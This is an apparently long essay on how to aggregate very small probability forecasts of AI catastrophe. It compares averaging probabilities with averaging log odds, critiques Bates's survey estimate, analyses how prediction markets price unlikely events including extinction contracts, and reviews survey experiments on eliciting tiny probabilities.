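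The argument's weak point is its assumption that the answers don't indicate who is right. In the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one reader imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1%, which would make a ticket a good buy. Another reader uses the same ten numbers but asks how likely someone is to catch, within a year, a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people reason from the length of the sequence and answer 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and answers 1 in 10. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million in both cases, which is acceptable for the lottery but far too low for the virus.

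A result by Neyman and Roughgarden helps explain why each side finds its own pooling method natural. Suppose two experts answer 10% and 50%, and someone who trusts them equally could copy one at random. If the penalty for error is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the mean, 30%, guarantees the largest improvement over copying. If the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the geometric mean of the odds, 25%, does. Forecasts of 0.01% and 1% receive nearly the same squared penalty, but their logarithmic penalties differ greatly if the event happens.

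### Have AI forecasters weighed the alternatives?

In reply to Ord, Sevilla proposed reconciling the two methods by averaging probabilities when forecasts start from mutually exclusive assumptions, as when each expert commits to one model, and averaging log odds when forecasters have already considered the alternatives and give an overall judgment.

The distinction matters a great deal in the coin example, and the same reasoning applies to two theories about AI, one implying a 50% chance of catastrophe and the other 0.1%. If two people each commit wholly to a different theory, the mean of their answers is eight times the geometric mean of odds. If each instead gives their own theory 90% credence and the rival theory 10%, their answers become 45% and 5.1%, with a mean of 25% and a geometric mean of odds of 17%. The choice of pooling method therefore matters much less once people have weighed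 each other's theories.

This suggests a rough test for very low answers. Someone who gives even a 1% chance to the theory that implies a 50% chance of catastrophe can't answer below 0.5% without contradicting themselves. An answer of 0.01% implies that the theory has at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of being true. The forecaster may have good reasons for giving it so little weight, or may never have considered it.

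The evidence on AI forecasters is mixed. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject. Some said their views were too complicated to express accurately as one number, for example because they had two separate peaks. These respondents had clearly considered more than one possibility. Ord, however, observes that scientific experts often run a single model, get something like one in a trillion, and report that as the probability without allowing for the model being wrong.

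Forecasts from people who have argued with the other side are better suited to averaging log odds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. Participants in such a project hear the opposing case, which respondents to an online questionnaire may not, but they can still give it almost no credence.

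Most samples probably contain both kinds of forecaster, in which case neither averaging method is right for the whole group. Researchers could identify which kind each respondent is by asking how likely people with much higher or lower estimates are to be right. Even for a group that has weighed everything, averaging log odds is only a default, since it doesn't correct for forecasters having separate evidence.

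### Zeros and trimming

A single answer of 0% forces the geometric mean of odds to zero. Ted Sanders called this "wrong on its face" in a discussion of Bates's essay in the comments on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). Sevilla replied that the analyst can ignore anyone who answers zero, because they are not taking the question seriously, and added that the arithmetic mean has the opposite fault of depending on the highest answer.

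Ignoring answers of 0% raises the pooled estimate if some people write 0% as shorthand for a very small number. Bates kept these answers but changed 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%. He left all other answers unchanged, so a respondent who wrote 0.1% counts as more confident that the event won't happen than one who wrote 0%. Bates called this slightly inelegant and expected it to make no material difference to the main results.

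Sevilla also suggested winsorizing, or replacing answers below the 5th percentile with the value at that percentile and answers above the 95th with the value at the 95th. In a large survey, this replaces a lone zero with a positive probability. If more than one respondent in twenty answers zero, the zeros remain, because the 5th percentile is also zero.

Trimming drops the extreme answers, which can remove most of the gap between the two pools. In the earlier five-forecaster example, dropping the lowest answer (0.01%) and the highest (20%) cuts the mean from 4.3% to 0.53%, but the geometric mean of odds only falls from 0.42% to 0.37%. Trimming makes sense if the analyst suspects that the 20% is a slip. But if one forecaster is right and nobody can tell which, the person at 20% is as likely to be right as anyone else, and an analyst who trims is assuming that this person is wrong.

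### Splitting a catastrophe into categories

*Average probabilities, not log odds* raises a further problem with averaging log odds. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and three experts each give a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. By symmetry, each outcome should get a third, and averaging the probabilities gives that result. Averaging the log odds gives each outcome 32.5%, so the total is 97.4% instead of 100%.

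That shortfall is small, but it can be much larger for rare events. Suppose two forecasters agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 10%. One gives a 10% chance to catastrophe from a system that escapes human control and 0.01% to catastrophe from deliberate misuse. The other reverses the two figures. If an analyst pools only their totals, the geometric mean of odds is 10%, as it should be when everyone agrees. If the analyst pools each route separately and adds the results, the total is 0.66%, a fifteenth as much. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 10% either way.

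A common remedy is to scale the pooled probabilities until they add up to 100%. This fixes the three-outcome case, but when the outcomes are the two routes and no catastrophe, it raises the total for the two routes to only 0.73%. Scaling also makes the results depend on which outcomes the questionnaire asks about. In the three-outcome case, asking about all the outcomes raises the probability of each from 32.5% to 33.3%, even though the experts' views are unchanged.

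Sevilla at first counted this as an argument against averaging log odds, but later concluded that a pooling method doesn't have to give the same result whether outcomes are merged before or after pooling. That defense is hard to accept for AI risk, where one survey may ask about extinction from any AI cause and another may list the causes separately. Readers who compare the two need a pooling method that doesn't lower the total probability when more causes are listed.

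Whether forecasters average probabilities or log odds, the result depends on whether they pool yearly risks or risks over a longer period. If two experts put the yearly risk at 1% and 0.01%, their risks over a century are 63% and 1.0%, with a mean of 32%. Averaging the yearly risks first and then compounding them gives 40%. If one of the experts is right, 40% is too high, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence for the lower estimate, and compounding a constant yearly rate leaves that evidence out.

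### The case of "Dissolving AI Risk"

These problems all arise in one estimate in Bates's essay. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's contest, which Schukraft had announced, although the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Bates set out to estimate the probability that an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes a catastrophe, given that someone builds one. The survey divided the route to catastrophe into six stages, adapted from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Respondents gave a probability for each stage, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

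| Stage | Pooled answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems (ones that pursue the goals people intend) are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| The damage grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
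| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Each figure is a geometric mean of odds, and the six multiply to 18.7%. Bates argued that this calculation hides the uncertainty at each stage. Bates's alternative came from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilizations when common estimates imply there should be many. In this method, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each stage, multiplies the six, and repeats the process 5,000 times. Because no probability exceeds 100%, a single low draw keeps the whole product low. More than half of the products were below 3%. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which Bates presented as the best estimate of the risk.

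The mean of the same 5,000 products is 9.7%. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in the comments on Schukraft's announcement that this should have been the headline figure. Sanders objected that the comparison with aliens fails. If a coin flip decided whether the universe holds ten billion civilizations or none, the average number would be five billion, which is a different quantity from the 50% chance of none. With an uncertain probability of catastrophe, the only quantity is the overall probability, so a 50% chance of a 1% risk and a 50% chance of a 49% risk make a 25% risk. Sanders softened the criticism after rereading the essay and seeing that it used the geometric mean to combine survey answers.

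Another reader showed that the 1.6% headline figure conflicts with Bates's interpretation of the simulation. Bates described the products as worlds that humanity might be living in, and 7.6% of them had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%. Under that interpretation, the mean is the only consistent summary. The 1.6% figure could be defended if the 5,000 products were people's considered opinions, but they are not.

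Bates replied that both averages are only summaries and that the essay was really about the distribution, but weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds. Bates described a house whose yearly risk of fire is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if someone else did. An owner who knows only the average risk would buy expensive insurance, when the sensible step is to find out who did the wiring. This is a good argument for researching which kind of world we live in, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right figure for a decision that has to be made before that research.

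### Independent stages

A separate objection, which Sevilla called the core problem with the essay, is that drawing each stage's answer at random from the respondents treats optimism at one stage as unrelated to optimism at the next. Suppose one respondent answers 10% at all six stages and another answers 99%. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If each stage's answer instead comes from one of the two at random, only one combination in 64 takes all six answers from the second respondent, and the mean falls to 2.6%.

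Bates agreed that this was the strongest argument against the method, but found only modest correlations between the stages in the survey. Bates also multiplied each respondent's six answers together, which avoids the problem. The table compares the results.

| Calculation | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pool each stage, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Mix respondents' stages at random, multiply, then pool | 9.7% | 1.6% |
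| Multiply each respondent's own stages, then pool | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Treating the stages as independent nearly halves the mean but reduces the geometric mean of odds by only about a third. The choice of pooling method has a larger effect, since the two results in the bottom row differ more than sevenfold. The geometric mean of odds also depends heavily on the order of the steps. For the same survey, pooling each stage first gives 18.7% because it gives extra weight to answers near 100%, while pooling the products gives 1.6% because it gives extra weight to products near zero.

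A few respondents account for much of the low result. Three of the 42 gave answers below 10% at three or four stages, so multiplying each one's answers together gives less than 0.1%. When a reader asked about excluding the most extreme answers, Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth at each stage, and the headline estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Sevilla recommended averaging people's overall probabilities of catastrophe in log odds. Bates had asked respondents for that probability directly, and the geometric mean of odds of their answers was 23.2%, ten times the figure from multiplying the same people's probabilities for each stage. Almost every respondent put the overall risk above 1.6%. The low headline figure therefore came mainly from multiplying answers about stages. People who answer 10% for each of four stages imply an overall risk of one in ten thousand, even if they would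 never give that estimate when asked directly.

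## How a betting market sets a price for an unlikely event

The way a market price pools traders' beliefs depends on how much money each trader has, how much risk each will take, and how long they must wait for a payout.

The standard contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of 5 cents, a buyer risks 5 cents to gain 95. A trader who thinks the event is less than 5% likely can bet against it by paying 95 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen. The two prices have to add up to a dollar, because otherwise traders could make a certain profit by buying or selling both contracts. A bet against the event ties up 19 times as much money as a bet on it, although people often read the 5-cent price as a probability of 5%.

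### From beliefs to a price

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2005) derived the price for traders who care only about expected profit and whose budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. Each trader spends their whole budget on whichever side of the bet looks profitable. Suppose everyone has $95 and the price is 5 cents. A buyer gets 1,900 contracts, while a seller can take the other side of only 100, at 95 cents each, so purchases match sales only if there are 19 sellers for every buyer. The price can therefore settle at 5 cents only if 5% of traders think the event is more than 5% likely. In general, the price equals the share of traders whose beliefs are above it.

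A price of 5 cents is compatible with very different average beliefs. The mean could be as low as 0.25%, if 95% of traders think the event impossible and the other 5% put its probability just above 5%. It could be as high as 9.75%, if 95% put the probability just below 5% and the rest are certain the event will happen. For a price p, the mean can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². Near zero this range is narrow in percentage points, which is why Manski describes such prices as very informative, but it is very wide in relative terms. At 50 cents, the upper limit (75%) is 3 times the lower limit (25%). At 5 cents it is 39 times the lower limit, and at 1 cent it is 199 times.

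The price doesn't necessarily improve when traders learn from it. Manski shows that if each trader's belief moves only part of the way toward the price, nobody switches between betting for and against the event, so the price stays the same.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, call Manski's model a worst case and let traders choose how much to bet. They begin with logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a trader. With wealth y, belief q and a price of p dollars, the trader picks the number of contracts x that maximizes

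q ln(y + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) ln(y − xp).

The best choice is x = y(q − p)/(p(1 − p)), where a negative x means a sale. Purchases must equal sales, so x must add up to zero across all traders. That happens only when the price is the mean of their beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Suppose the five forecasters from the earlier example, who answered 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 20%, each have $1,000 to trade with. The price is 4.3 cents, which matches their mean forecast of 4.3%. The forecaster at 20% buys about 3,790 contracts. The one at 0.1% sells 1,021 and the one at 0.01% sells 1,043, so a tenfold difference in their forecasts changes the trade by only 2%. If the forecaster at 20% had ten times as much money as each of the others, the price would rise to 14.4 cents.

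Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that weighting traders' beliefs by their wealth could improve a price if accurate traders become richer over time. This is less likely to work for catastrophes, because everyone who bets against one keeps winning until it happens, whether they put its chance at 1% or at one in a billion.

Under a different attitude to risk, the odds implied by the price are the geometric mean of the traders' odds. With constant absolute risk aversion, a trader's willingness to risk a given number of dollars doesn't depend on how rich they are. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's formula for this case, the size of a bet is proportional to the gap between the trader's log odds and the log odds of the price. If all traders are equally cautious, bets for and against the event balance when the log odds of the price equal the traders' average log odds.

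The next table compares the three types of trader. Its last column uses the earlier example of a large survey in which everyone's considered view is 0.1%, but the answers contain errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log odds.

| Traders | Price with the five forecasters | Price with the noisy survey |
|---|---|---|
| Care only about expected profit, equal budgets | 20 cents | 2.1 cents |
| Logarithmic utility, equal wealth | 4.3 cents | 0.30 cents |
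| Constant absolute risk aversion, equally cautious | 0.42 cents | 0.10 cents |

The same five beliefs produce prices that differ almost fiftyfold. When traders care only about expected profit, the price rises to the highest belief. Noise alone then makes a 0.1% event trade at 21 times the considered view, which is seven times the inflation in the ordinary mean.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that the price usually stays within about a percentage point of traders' mean belief when their beliefs span ten points. An error of that size hardly matters for a close election, but one extra point would raise a probability of 0.1% to 1.1%. They warn that prices near zero or one dollar are less reliable, particularly when beliefs differ widely.

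To gauge how cautious real traders are, they also compared market prices for American football games with probabilities from a forecasting contest that averaged 1,320 entrants per game. Prices tended to be further from 50% than the average forecast, which is consistent with traders being more cautious than logarithmic utility implies. Such caution would put the price of an unlikely event below the mean belief. But the entrants were not the traders, and football games don't show how traders behave when nearly everyone's belief is below 1%.

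### Private information and noise

Racetrack bettors tend to pay too much for unlikely winners and too little for likely ones, a pattern economists call the favorite-longshot bias. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010) explain both this bias and its reverse with a model of parimutuel betting, in which all the stakes go into a pool and the winners divide it. The market probability of an outcome is the share of the pool bet on it.

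The bettors in the model start with the same base rates. Each then receives private evidence, such as a tip about a horse, and they all bet one unit at the same moment. In the simplest version, two outcomes are equally likely at the start and everyone enjoys betting enough to take part, so each person backs the outcome they think more likely. An outsider who knows how often such bets are right can use the number on each side to calculate the real chance of each outcome. If a bet is right with probability c, each bet that one side has beyond the other side's total multiplies its odds by c/(1 − c).

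In Ottaviani and Sørensen's example, bets are right two-thirds of the time and one outcome leads by a single bet. The other bets cancel out, so the leader's real chance is two-thirds however many people bet. With one bettor, the market probability of the leader is 100%, so the leader is overpriced and the longshot is underpriced. With three bettors, the market probability is exactly two-thirds. With 101 bettors, it is 50.5%, so the leader is underpriced and the longshot is overpriced.

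The quality of the evidence matters as much as the number of bettors. In every row of the next table, a fifth of the bets are on the longshot, so its market probability is 20%.

| Bettors | Real chance of the longshot if bets are right 55% of the time | Real chance if bets are right two-thirds of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 11% |
| 10 | 23% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 8.3% | 0.02% |

The longshot is underpriced when there are few bettors and their evidence is weak, because its low share of the bets is mostly due to chance. It becomes overpriced as evidence accumulates. The market probability is an average of the bets, so, like an average of calibrated forecasts, it doesn't add up the separate evidence behind them.

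Lottery bets are pure noise, since no ticket holder knows anything about the draw. Every number is equally likely to win, but unpopular numbers are a better buy because their holders share the jackpot with fewer people. Ottaviani and Sørensen also predict that longshots become more overpriced when the track takes a larger cut, because people with middling beliefs stop betting first and the remaining bets carry more information relative to noise.

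The basic model doesn't transfer directly to AI catastrophe. It assumes that all outcomes start out equally likely, so a longshot is an outcome that attracted few bets rather than one that everybody considered rare from the beginning. The bias would also disappear if rational bettors could revise their bets after seeing the final odds, as Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* (2008) explains. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, people can see the current price and keep trading. Even then, prices can react too little to evidence if traders start from different base rates, as they probably do for AI.

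### Love of risk or misjudged probabilities

Other explanations of overpriced longshots concern the individual bettor. Suppose a horse has a 1% chance of winning and a $1 ticket pays back $50, so buyers lose half their money on average. A buyer might know the true chance and accept the expected loss for a chance at a big win. Or the buyer might mistakenly believe the horse has a 2% chance and think the ticket is fairly priced.

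Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, show that bets on the winner cannot reveal whether bettors misjudge chances or love risk, because either theory can fit the prices exactly. They therefore use combined bets, such as the exacta, in which the bettor names the first two horses in order. Simple bets at odds between 4 to 1 and 9 to 1 lose about the same amount on average. If bettors misjudge the chance at each step, an exacta on a 4-to-1 horse and a 9-to-1 horse should give similar returns in either order. If bettors love risk, they should accept a lower return on the riskier order, with the 9-to-1 horse first.

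Snowberg and Wolfers tested the theories on US races from 1992 to 2001. The model of misjudged probabilities came closer to the actual price for 58% of exactas, 54% of quinellas (the first two horses in either order) and 71% of trifectas (the first three in order). Some bets at long odds fit neither model well, so the evidence favors misjudgment without ruling out other causes.

The result concerns bettors who misjudge the chance of each step separately and then combine their estimates. A bettor who overestimates two successive 1% chances as 2% each will put the chance of both at 0.04%, when it is really 0.01%. Bettors who misjudged the whole combination in a single step would produce the same prices as bettors who love risk.

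The cause of the bias affects how to interpret a market price. If traders overestimate small probabilities, they would also give inflated answers when asked directly. If they instead like taking risks, their stated beliefs could be accurate even when the price is too high.

### The cost of waiting

A low price can also be too high when every trader is right about the probability. Suppose everyone knows that an event is impossible, but a contract on it trades at 3 cents. Betting against it costs 97 cents and is certain to pay a dollar in a year, a gain of 3.1%. A deposit at 4% earns more, so nobody has a reason to push the price down. If the annual interest rate is r and the contract settles in T years, betting against an impossible event earns no more than the deposit at any price up to 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T.

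| Years until settlement | Highest price at which a seller gains nothing over a 4% deposit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 cents |
| 2 | 7.5 cents |
| 5 | 17.8 cents |
| 10 | 32.4 cents |
| 100 | 98.0 cents |

The price also depends on buyers, who lose interest too, so these figures don't predict it. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, add the delay to Manski's model. If money invested elsewhere would grow by a factor of β before settlement, a trader buys at a price p only if their belief is above pβ, and sells only if it is below 1 − (1 − p)β. With a five-year wait and a 4% annual return, β is 1.22. At a price of 5 cents, buyers need a belief above 6.1%, while sellers need one below −16%, which is impossible. If nobody's belief is above 6.1%, there is no trade, and a displayed price of 5 cents provides very little evidence.

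Page and Clemen show that under fairly general conditions, a delay before settlement moves prices toward 50%, because it discourages buyers of the more expensive side of the bet most. Their model has only two dates, so it leaves out traders who sell now hoping to buy back at a lower price next month. Such traders could push a price below the levels in the table, but they need a reason to expect the price to fall before settlement.

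### Interest, fees and price steps

Exchanges can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on open bets. Maresca (2026) reports in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that Kalshi began doing this in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. Both base the interest on the current market value of a trader's position.

If an exchange paid the same 4% as a deposit, a person who bet against an impossible event would earn interest on the stake as well as the profit on the bet, so the break-even price would fall to zero. If the exchange paid 3%, the break-even price for a one-year contract would be about 1 cent. But some traders expect higher returns elsewhere. Someone who expects 8% from a stock fund, and ignores the difference in risk, still has a break-even price of 3.8 cents when the exchange pays 4%.

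Too few long-running markets had resolved by February 2026 to measure the effect of paying interest, so Maresca simulated markets with language models as traders. Extending the time to resolution from four days to two years added a pricing bias of 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 points in an earlier theoretical model. Interest removed about 83% of the effect of delay on accuracy and raised the share of traders' wealth in the market from 17% to 62%. The results suggest that interest works mainly by bringing in traders. But language models may trade more rationally than people, and even a bias of 0.72 points would make an event with a 0.1% probability trade at about 0.8%.

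How much a fee discourages traders from correcting a price depends on how the fee is calculated. *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) uses a fee of 0.05 × p × (1 − p) dollars per contract, where p is the price in dollars. At a price of 1 cent, the fee is about 0.05 cents, a twentieth of the most a seller can gain. A flat fee of 1% of the seller's 99-cent stake would take 0.99 cents and leave almost no reason to correct the price.

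Neither fees nor the cash that sellers must put up can fully explain why longshots are overpriced. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, find that buyers of cheap Polymarket contracts also lose money in markets without reported fees and in events where sellers have to put up less cash.

An exchange's minimum price step limits how low a price can go. If a $1 contract trades only in whole cents, its lowest positive price is 1 cent, which is ten times too high for an event with a 0.1% chance. Steps of a tenth of a cent would allow the right price, but an event with a 0.01% chance would have the same lowest price. At that price there may be offers to sell but no buyers, so the last trade is a poor guide to what anyone believes.

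### Contracts on human extinction

All these models assume that winners can collect and use their money, which nobody can do if AI kills everyone. A contract on human extinction is therefore worth nothing to a self-interested buyer, even one who thinks extinction is 50% likely. The seller wins whenever money is still useful. If traders lost nothing by tying up their money until the contract settled, the price should fall to zero whatever they believed.

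The cost of waiting has the opposite effect. If the contract runs for a century and pays no interest, a seller who could earn 4% elsewhere wants at least 98 cents, while the buyer will pay nothing. No price satisfies both, so they would never trade. A displayed price could then be far above or below the probability they believe is right.

Many definitions of AI catastrophe also cover events with survivors, who might be able to collect. Suppose a trader puts the probability of such a catastrophe at 10% and expects to collect in only a fifth of those cases. In the other four-fifths, money has no use, so losing the stake doesn't matter. Ignoring the cost of waiting, the trader breaks even at a fifth of the 1-to-9 odds of catastrophe, which is 1 to 45, or a price of 2.2 cents on the dollar. That price is less than a quarter of the trader's probability, even though the trader is honest and cares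 only about expected profit.

A catastrophe could also change the value of a dollar to traders. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that the event affects traders' wealth only through their bets, but a catastrophe would affect it in other ways too. A trader who expected to survive in poverty might pay more for a contract than its expected payout, as people do for insurance. A trader who expected money to become worthless would pay less.

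Play money doesn't solve the problem. Manifold, a site where people trade virtual currency, has hosted markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity. A trader who only wants a high balance should never bet on extinction, because they would be dead if the bet won. Some people may bet on it anyway to express a sincere view, but the price then depends on how much of their balance they are willing to give up.

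### Prepaid bets and self-resolving markets

One remedy is to pay in advance the person who expects the catastrophe. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns that AI could kill everyone. In return, Yudkowsky agreed to pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

This lets the believer spend the money while it is useful, but it also makes the bet a 13-year loan. Suppose someone would want 2% a year above inflation to postpone spending, leaving aside any risk of extinction. That person would break even on these terms if they put the chance of extinction at 35%. The break-even figure would be 50% for someone who wanted no compensation for waiting, and zero for someone who wanted 5.5% a year.

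Prepaid bets are poorly suited to small probabilities. Over 13 years, the difference between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of extinction is worth only about 0.07 percentage points of interest a year. A slight doubt about whether the borrower will repay would affect the terms more.

A self-resolving market pays forecasters without waiting for the outcome. In a design by Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen, forecasters report one after another, and the market has some chance of closing after each report. The organizer then pays nearly all of them according to how well they predicted the final report, which is used in place of the actual outcome because the last forecaster has seen all the earlier reports. Payment can arrive within weeks, which avoids the problem that nobody could collect after an extinction and removes most of the cost of waiting.

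Srinivasan, Karger and Chen prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium: a forecaster who expects everyone else to be honest gains nothing by lying. The proof doesn't guarantee that forecasters will expect honesty. A forecaster who is sure that the final report will be 1% does best to report 1%, whatever they believe the probability is.

The market may also fail to remove noise from the forecasts. This kind of scoring rewards forecasters for reporting the ordinary mean of the probabilities that the last forecaster might report. If the last forecaster's answer is as noisy as those in the survey example, where the considered view was 0.1%, everyone else does best by reporting 0.30%. The market also wouldn't correct an error that all the forecasters share, because it closes without comparing their reports with an outcome.

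## Experiments on how people state very small probabilities

Every pooled forecast, including a market price, depends on probabilities that people have in mind or write down. When the probability is near zero, the number someone writes down can depend more on how a researcher asks the question than on what the person knows about the event.

### The "1 in X" survey

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) about threats to humanity. The institute also surveyed the public. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explains how the survey worked.

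The institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them for percentages. It then recontacted the same people and showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

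| Event by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median when asked for "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. In the earlier five-forecaster example, changing the pooling method changed the result by a factor of at most 160. Here both results are medians, yet they differ by a factor of 600,000.

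Facts about lightning and presidents are not evidence about AI, so at least one set of answers must misstate what these people would believe on reflection, but the survey doesn't show which. The percentages may be too high, because someone who means "almost certainly not" may pick one of the lowest whole numbers. Karger suspects that many people who give a low percentage can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. Karger also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of human extinction from AI and then put it at about 15%.

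The "1 in X" answers could just as well be too low, because a list of rare events can lead people to put extinction at the bottom of it. When the institute later removed the lowest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thinks these respondents may be badly calibrated or may only be trying to say that the risk is very small. In the second case, their number depends on the list and shouldn't be pooled as a probability.

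The follow-up changed the answer format and added the low examples at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the drop each caused. In online discussions of the result, one person blamed the examples and another blamed the format. The second person argued that people mostly see "1 in X" in contexts like lotteries, and that "1 in 1,000" sounds like a bigger risk than "0.1%", so someone who wants to convey "extremely unlikely" would need a much larger X.

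Researchers could separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples by randomly assigning people to four groups. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in the "1 in X" format. Within each pair, one group would see examples of risks down to 1 in 10 million, and the other would see only common risks, down to 1 in 100. The experiment would explain the drop in estimates, but it wouldn't show what the probability of extinction is.

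Percentages also vary between surveys. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports an earlier US survey on the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, well above the 2% in the XPT's public sample. The samples differed, so wording may not fully explain the difference.

### Would experts shift as much?

The result matters most for AI risk if experts and superforecasters would shift in the same way. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in these groups because most of the XPT's experts had already thought about these risks and had settled views, and superforecasters are more practiced with probabilities than other educated people.

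A critic accepted both points but replied that the public's answers had shifted so much that even a far smaller shift would greatly change the results. The XPT medians for extinction caused by AI were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. If a change of format lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, they would become about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. As of September 2024, the institute had not asked either group the "1 in X" question.

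Even experts can find it hard to state probabilities in their own field. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), specialists in esophageal cancer had to mark probabilities on a line labeled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They found the scale uncomfortable and seemed to space their marks partly for appearance. Picturing a hundred patients with particular characteristics was little better, because the disease is uncommon in the Netherlands, where they worked. Before the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommended in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that even experienced forecasters practice on probabilities below 1%.

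The size of the effect is unknown. Someone who has defended a figure of 3% for years would probably not write "1 in 30 million" after reading about the odds of a lightning strike. But an expert who has only thought of the risk as "small but not negligible" could plausibly put it at 1% or 1 in 10,000.

### Random error in answers

People's answers to the same question vary at random. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that accurate judgments reported with random error could produce two findings that seem to contradict each other. When researchers start from events of known probability, they usually find that people's answers are too close to the middle of the scale. When they start from the answers and check how often the events happen, they usually find that the answers are too extreme.

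Suppose 300 hazards each have a real chance of 0.01%, another 300 have 0.1%, and another 300 have 1%. Someone estimates all 900. In each group, half the estimates are right, a quarter are ten times too high, and a quarter are ten times too low. The average estimate in each group is about three times the real chance, so this person seems to overestimate rare events. Grouping the same estimates by their size, rather than by the real chance, gives a different impression.

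| Answer | Number of hazards given that answer | Their average real chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 75 | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 225 | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 0.30% |
| 1% | 225 | 0.70% |
| 10% | 75 | 1% |

The hazards rated 0.001% are ten times as likely as the person said, so now the person seems to underestimate rare events. These lowest answers are too low because downward errors produced them, just as upward errors produced the answers of 10%.

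A survey about AI catastrophe collects many answers about one event, as in the first way of looking at the data, so errors of this kind push the mean up. The table is a better guide to a single extreme answer. If a respondent says one in a billion, or 90%, some of the gap between that answer and everyone else's is probably error.

Random error can produce these patterns, but that doesn't prove it is the cause in any particular experiment. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) critiques the paper on this question.

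Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges*, applied the same approach to averages. They predicted that if people's estimates are independent, given the truth, their average would be highly diagnostic, meaning that it separates true statements from false ones well even if it is too cautious. If the estimates differ only by random error, and not because people have different information, the average may instead be well calibrated. This distinction implies that averaging one person's repeated answers should help less than averaging different people's, because a second answer from the same person cancels some error but adds no knowledge.

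Two studies supported these predictions, even when the estimates only roughly met the conditions. Averaging across people improved the estimates substantially with as few as two to six judges, while averaging several estimates from one person improved them less.

In *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, Park and Budescu describe a type of task in which people choose the more likely of two statements, for example about which of two cities has more inhabitants, and give their confidence from 50% to 100%. Such questions rarely warrant a confidence of 99.9%, so the results are weak evidence about whether people can tell 0.1% from 0.01%.

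### Rounding, "fifty-fifty" and careless answers

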